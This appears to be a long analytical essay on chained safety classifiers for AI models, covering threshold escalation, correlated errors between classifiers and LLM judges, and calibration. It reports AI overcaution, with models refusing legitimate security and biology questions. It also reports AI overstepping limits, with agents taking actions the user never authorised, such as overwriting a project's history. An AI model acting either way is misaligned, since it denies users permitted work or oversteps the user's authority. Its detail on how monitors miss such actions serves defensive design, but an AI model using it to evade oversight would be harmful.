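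People who defend computer networks have a similar problem because they have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to three models from 2024 while defending live systems in a competition. The models refused 12% of all requests, but 34% of those about analyzing malware and 44% of those about making systems harder to attack. Among requests that used words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50% of those that mentioned having permission and 29% of those that didn't. The requests most similar to a refused one were also refused 33% of the time, compared with 12% for those most similar to an answered one. A defender who meets one false alarm is therefore more likely to meet another while working on the same problem.

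### Correcting the threshold

When mistakes are independent, an upstream alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by the same amount whatever the downstream score is. When classifiers share mistakes, a high downstream score makes an upstream alarm less surprising even for a harmless item, so the alarm adds less. The corrected rule uses the alarm's likelihood ratio among items with the same downstream score:

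*flag the item if (likelihood ratio of the score) × (likelihood ratio of the alarm, given the score) > bar*

The combined likelihood ratio of the score and the alarm must still reach the bar that applied before the alarm, which is 118 in the example service. Suppose the upstream and downstream scores there have a correlation of 0.5, both among threats and among harmless items, and that upstream scores also follow normal curves. Among items with a downstream score of 2.34, the upstream classifier then flags 86% of threats and 9.1% of harmless items, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 instead of 90. The score itself has a likelihood ratio of 12.4, and 12.4 × 9.5 is about 118, so the threshold after an alarm should be 2.34. The threshold therefore falls by 0.75, half the 1.50 that independence would justify.

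The next table shows the daily results for items the upstream classifier flags, 90 of which are threats. As before, a false positive costs 1 and a missed threat costs 85.

| Threshold after an alarm | Total cost if independent | False positives at correlation 0.5 | Threats caught at correlation 0.5 | Total cost at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 (no move) | 4,110 | 230 | 45 | 4,050 |
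| 2.34 | 2,040 | 1,260 | 70 | 2,920 |
| 1.59 | 1,170 | 3,850 | 85 | 4,290 |

The threshold of 1.59, the best for independent classifiers, now costs more than never escalating. It produces nearly seven times as many false positives as it would if the classifiers were independent. An operator could not foresee this from each classifier's own error rates, because those rates are the same whether or not the classifiers are independent.

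If the downstream classifier already uses all the evidence behind the upstream alarm, the alarm's likelihood ratio given the downstream score is 1 and the threshold should stay the same. Lowering it would count the same evidence twice. The blended score that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude already includes the first classifier's evidence, so it needs no separate escalation for the same exchange.

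### Chains of language-model judges

Many recent chains use a language model to check a simpler program's alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a tool that attacked an AI model and reported many successes. Most of these were actually refusals, which the tool's pattern-matching scorer counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

They calculate how much a second stage could help. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and the scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Its precision is 0.14. If a language model then reviews only the flagged responses and upholds 85% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, precision rises to 0.57. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model would remove about 256 of the 285 false alarms.

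This result assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the scorer's. Suppose the judge repeats the scorer's verdict on some of the flagged responses and judges the rest independently. If it repeats the verdict on 20% of them, precision is 0.33. At 60% precision is 0.19, and at 100% it is back to 0.14. Noumi and colleagues call two prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency", and they warn that models from the same family also tend to fail on the same inputs.

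Similar classifiers don't always make the same mistakes. The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode differ only in their final instruction, yet the second clears nearly all of the first one's false alarms. The first stage is quick and cautious, so many of its mistakes disappear once the second stage reasons about the action. But if both stages rely on the same false assumption, the second won't correct the mistakes that result.

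Experiments with language-model judges have found many mistakes of the second kind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a cheap classifier that grades essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The language models repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident. If the mistakes had been independent, they would have repeated about 50%. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The correct answers were human ratings, so some of the shared "mistakes" may reflect rating conventions that nobody explained to the judges.

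Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested a chain on two websites built with deliberate security flaws for training. Of the 200 test cases, 87 were real vulnerabilities. A commercial scanner, Burp Suite, flagged 70 of these and 21 harmless cases. A language model then checked each alarm by reading the website's response to a fresh copy of the scanner's request. With the main set of instructions, it dismissed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 real vulnerabilities. It therefore confirmed 77% of the real vulnerabilities that the scanner had flagged and 52% of the false alarms, which gives its confirmation a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

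The results by type of vulnerability suggest why the second stage added so little.

| Type of vulnerability | False alarms cleared | Real vulnerabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (smuggling commands to a database) | 10 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page) | 0 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Command injection | 0 of 4 | 18 of 18 |
| File inclusion | 0 of 1 | 18 of 18 |

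A real injection and a harmless request that happens to contain SQL code can both trigger a database error message, and the two responses look much alike. With cross-site scripting, the page's text is the same whether or not the planted script would run. The language model couldn't settle such cases from the text, and Sun and colleagues conclude that these cases need a test in a real browser.

The study also shows how grouping alarms can link mistakes, because a single verdict may cover both false alarms and real vulnerabilities. Burp Suite combined its 91 detections into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false ones were in about five alerts that also contained real vulnerabilities. When the language model had to give one verdict per alert, the best results cleared nine false alarms and kept 52% of all real vulnerabilities detectable. Separate verdicts cleared ten and kept 62%. With a second scanner,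 ZAP, 26 of the 27 false alarms shared groups with real vulnerabilities, so rejecting a whole group to remove them would also discard real ones. Separate verdicts cleared eight and kept 48 of the 55 real vulnerabilities that ZAP had found.

The percentages are very uncertain because there were only 21 false alarms from Burp Suite. The 95% confidence interval for the share that the language model cleared is 19% to 76%. The problem with grouping doesn't depend on those percentages, and it would affect any system that gives one verdict on a whole account.

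### Measuring and reducing shared mistakes

The simplest test is to collect upstream alarms that a reviewer has found to be false and run the downstream classifier on them. In the look-alike example, the second classifier would flag one of every 200 if the classifiers' errors were independent, but it would flag 128 of every 200. Setting a threshold takes more data, because the operator has to sort labeled items by downstream score and, within each score range, compare how often the upstream classifier flags threats with how often it flags harmless items. Real threats may be too rare for this, and simulated ones may be easier to recognize.

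Some methods need few or no labels. *Sampling procedure to estimate risk probabilities in access-control security systems* (Jacobson, Kobza and Nakayama, 2000) uses the numbers of alarms and clearances in normal operation to estimate how common threats are and how likely an alarm is to be false. Gorbett and colleagues ask two language models about pairs of contradictory statements, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both statements, they share a mistake, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. The method gives only a minimum for how often the models share mistakes, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right.

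For larger groups of judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a small set of trusted answers to estimate the average correlation between mistakes, *ρ*. The evidence from *n* judges is then worth about as much as that from

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent judges. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. The average can mislead, however. When a few judges share a blind spot, it may fall even as majority votes become less reliable.

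The usual advice for reducing shared mistakes is to choose models from different companies, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company. Three models from different companies made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Pairing a leading model with a smaller, weaker one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But a panel that mixed both kinds was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone on one test, and more accurate on another.

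Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but hardly changed how many false statements both models accepted. The models were wrong so often that about half of their shared mistakes would have happened by chance, without any correlation. For classifiers with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the correlation would account for nearly all shared false positives, and the same reduction would lower their number from about 1,800 per million harmless items to 1,300.

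Classifying look-alikes more accurately can achieve more. If each classifier in the look-alike example flagged 40% of them instead of 80%, the number flagged by both would fall from 3,200 to 800. Halving the false positive rate on all other items would prevent less than one false positive shared by both classifiers. Anthropic's August update took this approach by describing benign uses of biology in detail in the classifier's rules and retraining it.

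A second stage can also use evidence that the first one lacks. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the language model cleared ten false alarms when it saw the response to a fresh request, but only seven when it relied on the scanner's saved response. When the classifiers screen a user's messages, the new evidence might be who the user is. The students in the competition made matters worse by saying they had permission, which any attacker could say. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards, so a biologist's access no longer depends only on how a request looks.

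## What do AI safeguards do after an alarm?

Only two of five publicly described safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI lower a threshold after an alarm. Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's defense against questions about making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, lowers it for the exchange that set off the alarm. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters lower it for the user's later messages. The other three safeguards pass an action to a slower classifier, hand the conversation to a weaker model, or, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspend access.

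| Safeguard | What an alarm changes | Who or what it affects | How long it lasts | Does a threshold fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A second classifier scores the exchange, and a stronger alarm reduces the score it needs for a refusal | One exchange | One response | Yes, for the same exchange |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A slower stage decides whether to block the action | One action | One decision | No |
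| Fallback on Claude Fable and recent Opus models | A less capable model answers | One conversation | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back | No |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Access to the model stops | One user or a whole organization | Seven days, unless OpenAI restores access sooner | No |
| Enhanced safety filters | The detection models become more sensitive | One user | Until a period with few or no violations | Yes, for later messages |

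### A second classifier with a movable threshold

The first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ is a probe, a simple formula that turns Claude's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) into a score. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this job.

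Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage dismissed about 109 of every 110 alarms.

The second classifier doesn't decide alone. For escalated exchanges, the system blends the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score*

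If *T* is the final score at which the system refuses, the second classifier has to reach

*(T − 0.55 × probe's score) ÷ 0.45*

Each extra point from the probe lowers this requirement by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22 points. Both scores are log odds, so they can be converted to probabilities. The table shows the effect for an illustrative *T* of 2.

| Probe's score | Probability of harm according to the probe | Score the second classifier needs | The same score as a probability |
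|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3.22 | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.00 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.78 | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | −0.44 | 39% |

In the last row, the system refuses even though the second classifier, on its own, rates the exchange as more likely harmless than harmful. This is a continuous form of threshold escalation, because how far the threshold moves depends on the strength of the alarm.

The size of the adjustment is close to the theoretical ideal. If both scores were accurate and their errors were independent, the evidence in them would add up, so each extra point from the probe should lower the score required from the second classifier by one point. Cunningham and colleagues found that weighting the two scores equally, which has this effect, was nearly optimal in tests on recorded attacks.

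The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but a blended score makes this easier to handle. In the same tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the combined score flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. If both parts score the same harmless exchanges too high, their combined scores will also be high, and the threshold has to rise to keep the rate at 0.1%. An operator who instead lowers a separate threshold after an alarm has to test the two classifiers together to make the same correction.

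As in any filter chain, the first stage sets the worst case, which here is a refusal of 5.5% of exchanges.

The system scores the text while Claude is writing, and a single flag blocks everything that follows, so a long response gives the system many chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), and in use the probe keeps a running average. This makes one token with an unusually high score much less likely to stop a harmless answer.

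### What the second stage bought

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. They paid people to look for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
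| Previous generation, which checks prompts and responses separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter chain | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then blended score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large and well established. The improvement in security is less certain because attackers found only one vulnerability in the last version. If that version were as vulnerable as the two-stage chain, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the chance would be about 12%. The attackers' target questions and payments also changed between tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

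The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the original system in 2025. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% in the table. The final version also refuses slightly more queries than the two-stage chain. These figures count all refused queries, including any real attacks, so the false positive rate should be a little lower.

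The two-stage chain in the third row passes exchanges to its second stage without changing any threshold. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold as if it would score all traffic. In principle, they could have set that threshold lower. A first stage that flags 10% of harmless traffic and nearly all attacks has a likelihood ratio of about 10, which would justify lowering the next threshold by 0.77 in the example service. A chain's designers can lower the threshold once, in advance, because every item that reaches the second stage has already set off an alarm.

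OpenAI has used a similar chain for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, followed by one that uses more compute to look for harm. A first alarm of this kind mostly identifies a topic, so it would be a poor reason to suspect the user.

### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the probe and the external classifier work well together because their errors are more independent than those of two external classifiers. When the classifiers ranked exchanges from attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the safeguards), the Haiku-based classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to that of a smaller external classifier. Blending the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped far more attacks than either did alone, while blending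 the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain.

All three learned from the same underlying examples, but the external classifiers read the text of the exchange, while the probe reads Claude's activations. Using different evidence seems to have helped more than adding another classifier that reads the same text.

But the comparison used attacks, so it mainly concerns misses. It can't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, and that overlap determines how far the threshold should move. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A second stage can clear many of those requests, but the blend still gives slightly more than half the weight to the probe score that flagged them. Measuring the correlation again on harmless scientific questions would show how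 much the false alarms overlap.

### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is an ordinary filter chain whose second stage is less sensitive than its first. Fixed rules approve routine actions, such as reading a file or editing one in the user's project, and the two stages classify the rest.

Besides the harmless and overreaching actions described earlier, Anthropic tested the chain on artificial attempts to leak data. Dividing the full chain's results by the first stage's gives the share of alarms that the second stage upholds.

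| Test set | Flagged by the first stage | Blocked by the full chain | Share of alarms upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions, treated as harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 93.4% | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 98.2% | 94.3% | 96% |

The second stage is therefore about 19 times as likely to uphold a correct alarm about an overreaching action as a false one. For the language model that Sun and colleagues used to check a security scanner's alarms, the ratio was only about 1.5. A block by the full chain has a likelihood ratio of about 208, compared with 11 for a first-stage alarm. If one action in 1,000 overreached, 1% of first-stage alarms and 17% of the full chain's blocks would be correct. Most blocks would still be false, but they would interrupt Claude's work far less often than if every first-stage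 alarm blocked an action.

The estimate for harmless actions is fairly reliable because 0.4% of 10,000 is about 40 blocks. The estimate for overreaching actions is much less reliable, since a 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate would be 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The two stages differ by only about five missed actions.

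Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. A user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might then overwrite the project's history. The classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the history, which the user never mentioned. More reasoning in the second stage doesn't necessarily help, because it creates more chances to justify an action that the first stage would have blocked immediately.

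A block doesn't make the classifier stricter about the next action, because Claude receives the refusal as a tool result, and Anthropic removes tool results from the text that the classifier reads. A separate counter triggers a handover to a human after repeated blocks.

Auto mode also includes a probe that scans web pages, files and other material for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent). If the probe raises an alarm, Claude still receives the material, but with a warning to treat it as suspect. As in threshold escalation, an alarm makes a later part of the system more cautious, but here that part is Claude itself. The action classifier receives neither the material nor the warning, so an injection that misleads Claude can't directly mislead the classifier.

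### Handing the conversation to a weaker model

On Claude Fable models, an alarm changes which model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the current rules. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology or building the most advanced AI models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning get no answer from any model.

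The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case an alarm pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves.

Recent Opus models work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and both models pass flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less able than Fable 5 to assist with dangerous research.

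After a biology alarm, a less capable model with less strict biology safeguards takes over, which is nearly the opposite of threshold escalation. The change fits the rule for setting thresholds, since a miss does less harm when the model is less capable. In the example service, if a miss did a tenth as much harm, the threshold should rise by 0.77. The same reasoning can justify a stricter setting for a more capable model. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for hacking requests because the model was better at hacking.

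A false alarm can still affect many harmless messages. If one occurs at a random point in a 20-message conversation and the user never switches back, the weaker model will answer about ten of the messages on average. The safeguards may not have flagged any of the messages after the alarm.

Switching back doesn't always help, because the safeguards check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files, search results and Claude's memory of past conversations. If the flagged text is still there, it may trigger the same safeguard again, even if the user's new message is about something else. The text may also come from a web page or file that the user never read. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again.

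Repeated alarms of this kind are poor evidence about the user. Suppose a harmless sentence reliably triggers a classifier, and the user switches back to Fable and sends two more messages without deleting it. The log will contain three alarms, all from one mistake. A rule that escalates accounts after three alarms would escalate this user's account, so such a rule should count the flagged text only once. These alarms also differ from the chain reactions measured by the reproduction number, because no threshold has moved and deleting the sentence ends them.

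Users also pay for some false alarms. When Anthropic's safeguards stop a request before Claude responds, Anthropic still charges for it if it concerns biology, advanced AI development or the extraction of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The rate was therefore higher for hacking, where it doesn't charge for stopped requests.

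### Early complaints about Fable

Fable 5's safeguards drew complaints as soon as the model launched in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback at first but soon worked normally. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

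The pseudonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small test that put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security or the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

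The 36% overall rate depends on the choice of subjects, so it is a poorer guide to ordinary use than the results for each subject. At launch, the biology safeguard reacted to the topic of a question much more than to its danger, which fits Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology. An account-wide penalty for these alarms would have singled out students.

Fallback harms the user much less than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. When its safeguards diverted tasks to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that they diverted about 15% of the tasks. But the two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may not be entirely due to the weaker model.

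The strongest objections concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 launched, an alarm about advanced AI development triggered worse answers with no notice to the user. After a day of protest from researchers, Anthropic apologized and replaced this with a visible fallback, which it added to its *System Card* (2026). Besides raising a question of honesty, hidden interventions make false alarms harder to correct, because a user who gets a poor answer has no reason to report a classifier's mistake.

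Complaints continued through the summer. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### How often do Fable's safeguards trigger?

At the June launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Other published figures look very different because they count different things.

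| Figure | What it counts | System |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Fable 5 at launch |
| 0.05% | Queries refused | Constitutional Classifiers++ on Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025 |
| 0.03% | Traffic affected by the safeguard for advanced AI development alone | Fable 5 at launch (an estimate) |

The 0.05% figure comes from an older model and a much narrower set of forbidden subjects, so it doesn't apply to Fable. Rates per session are also higher than rates per query. At 0.05% per query, about 5% of sessions with 100 queries would have at least one refusal.

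Fallback to a weaker model adds another way to count how much a safeguard affects. Suppose every session has 20 messages, alarms occur at random, and 5% of sessions have at least one. About 0.26% of messages would set off an alarm when first checked. But because the conversation stays on the weaker model after an alarm, that model would answer about 2.6% of all messages. All three percentages would accurately describe the same safeguard.

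In August 2026, Anthropic reported cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. In September, it promised Claude Code users in *Made with Fable 5.1* about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

These reductions aren't enough to calculate a new overall rate. The mix of biology, hacking and other alarms at launch is unknown, and the 60% reduction is relative to Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards, which may not be the ones it had at launch. Anthropic says that when it restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, it had added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. If the baseline includes that classifier, the reduction since launch is smaller than 60%.

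Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a change in policy rather than better classification, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. An alarm about such a request, which was correct under the old policy, would be a false positive under the new one. For the most recent model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology still go to weaker models, but it doesn't give a rate.

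### Suspending a user or an organization

OpenAI's response can affect much more than one conversation. The company runs cybersecurity checks on API models that it considers especially capable of hacking, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If the checks find enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access.

Who loses access to OpenAI's models depends on whether the company using them identifies its own users. A company that builds a product on the models can attach a "safety identifier" to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI may then suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. If the company sends no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company.

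Pooling alarms across a company's users makes false suspensions much more likely. Suppose a company has 100 harmless users who each send 100 requests a day, and the safeguards wrongly flag one request in 1,000. If five alarms in a day trigger a suspension, a single user would reach that limit by chance about once in 14 million days. The company would average ten false alarms a day and reach the limit on 97% of days. A fixed number of alarms therefore can't be right for both a single user and a large company, but OpenAI gives no figures for its real thresholds and may well adjust them for traffic.

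A correct alarm can do the same damage, because without identifiers, one customer who tries to write malware can cost everyone else access.

For organizations that have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data, the safeguards may also stop individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through a response. One likely reason is that OpenAI has less stored material to review later. These customers can therefore have a single request blocked immediately and also be suspended if alarms accumulate.

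Suspending a user is more severe than lowering a classifier's threshold, but it can't make false alarms multiply, because a suspended user sends nothing for the classifier to flag. The danger is in the count of alarms that leads to the suspension, particularly if one harmless project produces many similar alarms.

OpenAI also makes exceptions for people it has vetted. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that its monitors might affect legitimate security work and offered a program based on identity and trust, much like Anthropic's program for life scientists.

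Anthropic's safeguards may come to depend more on the user's account. Anthropic says on its Opus 5 page that it is refining them by "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests, but it doesn't list the signals. Signals such as a verified employer could reduce false alarms without any feedback from past alarms. But if the signals include the account's past alarms, a false alarm could make the classifier more sensitive to the same user's next request, as it can under the enhanced safety filters.

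## How can costs be written into the escalation rule?

The safeguards described above respond to alarms with anything from a second look at one action to a week's suspension for a whole company. The example service has so far counted one miss as equal to 85 false alarms, whatever it does to the people it flags. But a false alarm that suspends an account does far more harm than one that delays a message, so each response needs its own threshold.

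The earlier rule for flagging an item works for any action once it includes the share of the harm that the action prevents:

*probability of a threat × harm × share of the harm prevented > probability of innocence × cost to an innocent person*

Suppose that a real threat does 10,000 units of harm, that blocking the request prevents 90% of it, and that a false block does 20 units of harm to an innocent user. Blocking is better than doing nothing if the probability of a threat is above about 0.22% (odds of 20 to 9,000). An upstream alarm alone puts the probability at 0.89%, so the service should block a flagged item unless the downstream classifier's result brings the probability below that threshold. The harm from a false block depends on what the user can do next. It is low in Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, because Claude can usually try another approach.

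Designers have to measure all these costs from the same baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how easily this goes wrong, using a cost table published with a set of German credit data. The table assigned a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Suppose a bank makes one good loan and one bad loan, and refuses one customer who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It earns 1 from the good loan, loses 5 on the bad one and gains nothing from the refusals, so it ends up 4 worse off. Four good loans would leave it 4 better off. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the table gives them costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

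Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses from the position before the decision, which for a safeguard is doing nothing. The harm that a block prevents then counts as a benefit, and also counting missed threats as losses would count the same harm twice.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A safeguard could similarly assign a much larger cost to malware than to spam.

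### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so that one in ten of the items it rates at 10% are threats. It can rank items well without being calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking of patients, and therefore the ROC curve, would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

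Guard models, which check another AI model's inputs and outputs, are often badly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. They grouped the verdicts by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and averaged the gaps. The lowest average gap for any model was 14 percentage points on prompts and 11 on responses. Most of the models were overconfident. One model classified prompts containing jailbreaks very accurately but still had a gap of 35 points on them.

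More recent models do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 8.75 points for its own guard model and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, which ranks items slightly better. But its model's "unsafe probability" assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common, so a rating of 90% means a likelihood ratio of 9. In the example service, where one item in 10,000 is a threat, the real probability would be 0.09% for an average item and, if the two classifiers' errors were independent, 7.5% for an item that the upstream classifier had flagged. The rating would justify blocking only the flagged item.

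Elkan proved a general correction for this problem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

*corrected odds = stated odds × (real base odds ÷ base odds in the training data)*

It works if the base rate has changed but threats and harmless items each still look as they did in training. Elkan also advises against building costs into a classifier by duplicating or discarding training examples, which has little effect on the standard methods the paper examines. It is better to train on the data as they are and apply the costs to the probabilities afterward.

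A classifier with a low average gap between predicted and actual probabilities can still lead to bad decisions about rare threats. If it put the chance of a threat at 0.1% for items where it was really 1%, its average gap would grow by less than one percentage point. But the service would leave those items alone when it should block them. So designers need to check calibration around the probabilities at which the action changes, which takes many labeled items.

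Some scores contain too little information to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so an operator had almost nothing in between to adjust. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Na's own model, which gives a score without any reasoning, had an average calibration gap of 4.3 points. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant chosen on labeled data, reduced the gap to 1.5.

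Such corrections may fail when the data changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on sources they had not seen in training. The threshold that best balanced precision and detection was 0.01, far below the usual default of 0.5, and calibration varied between sources. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right. On new data they ranked the verdicts well, but even the best model had an average gap of about 21 points between its estimates and the guard's actual accuracy. An operator should therefore recalibrate on recent traffic that has passed through the whole chain, which also accounts for mistakes the classifiers share.

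### A ladder of actions

If the service has a usable probability, it can compare several actions at once. Suppose it can also slow a request down, which prevents half the harm and costs an innocent user 5 units, or suspend the account, which prevents all the harm and costs an innocent user 500 units. The table gives the expected values for an item that has set off the upstream alarm, before the downstream classifier scores it.

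| Action | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost to innocent users | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow the request | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| Block the request | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| Suspend the account | 89 | 496 | −406 |

Blocking is best. Compared with a block, a suspension prevents 1,000 more units of harm if the threat is real, but does 480 more units of harm to the user if they are innocent. Suspension is therefore better than blocking only when the odds of a threat are above 480 to 1,000, a probability of about 32%. Suspension is better than doing nothing above a probability of 4.8%, but that threshold doesn't settle the choice because the service can also block.

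Comparing neighboring actions in the same way gives a threshold for each action. The last two columns show the probabilities as scores on the downstream classifier, again assuming independent errors.

| Action | Best from a probability of | Downstream threshold after an upstream alarm | Downstream threshold after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.10% | 0.77 | 3.03 |
| Block | 0.37% | 1.21 | 3.47 |
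| Suspend | 32% | 2.83 | 5.09 |

All three thresholds are 2.26 lower after an alarm than after silence, because the costs don't affect the size of this shift. A designer can therefore change a cost without recalculating the effect of an alarm, or replace the upstream classifier without revisiting the costs.

If the service blocked every flagged item without further checks, it would gain about 610,000 units a day. If it used the downstream score and the three thresholds, it would gain about 803,000. Under the second policy, it would leave 7,800 of the 9,999 harmless flagged items alone, slow about 1,100, block about 1,100, and suspend about 24 innocent users. It would also suspend 51 of the 90 senders of real threats and block 35 of their requests.

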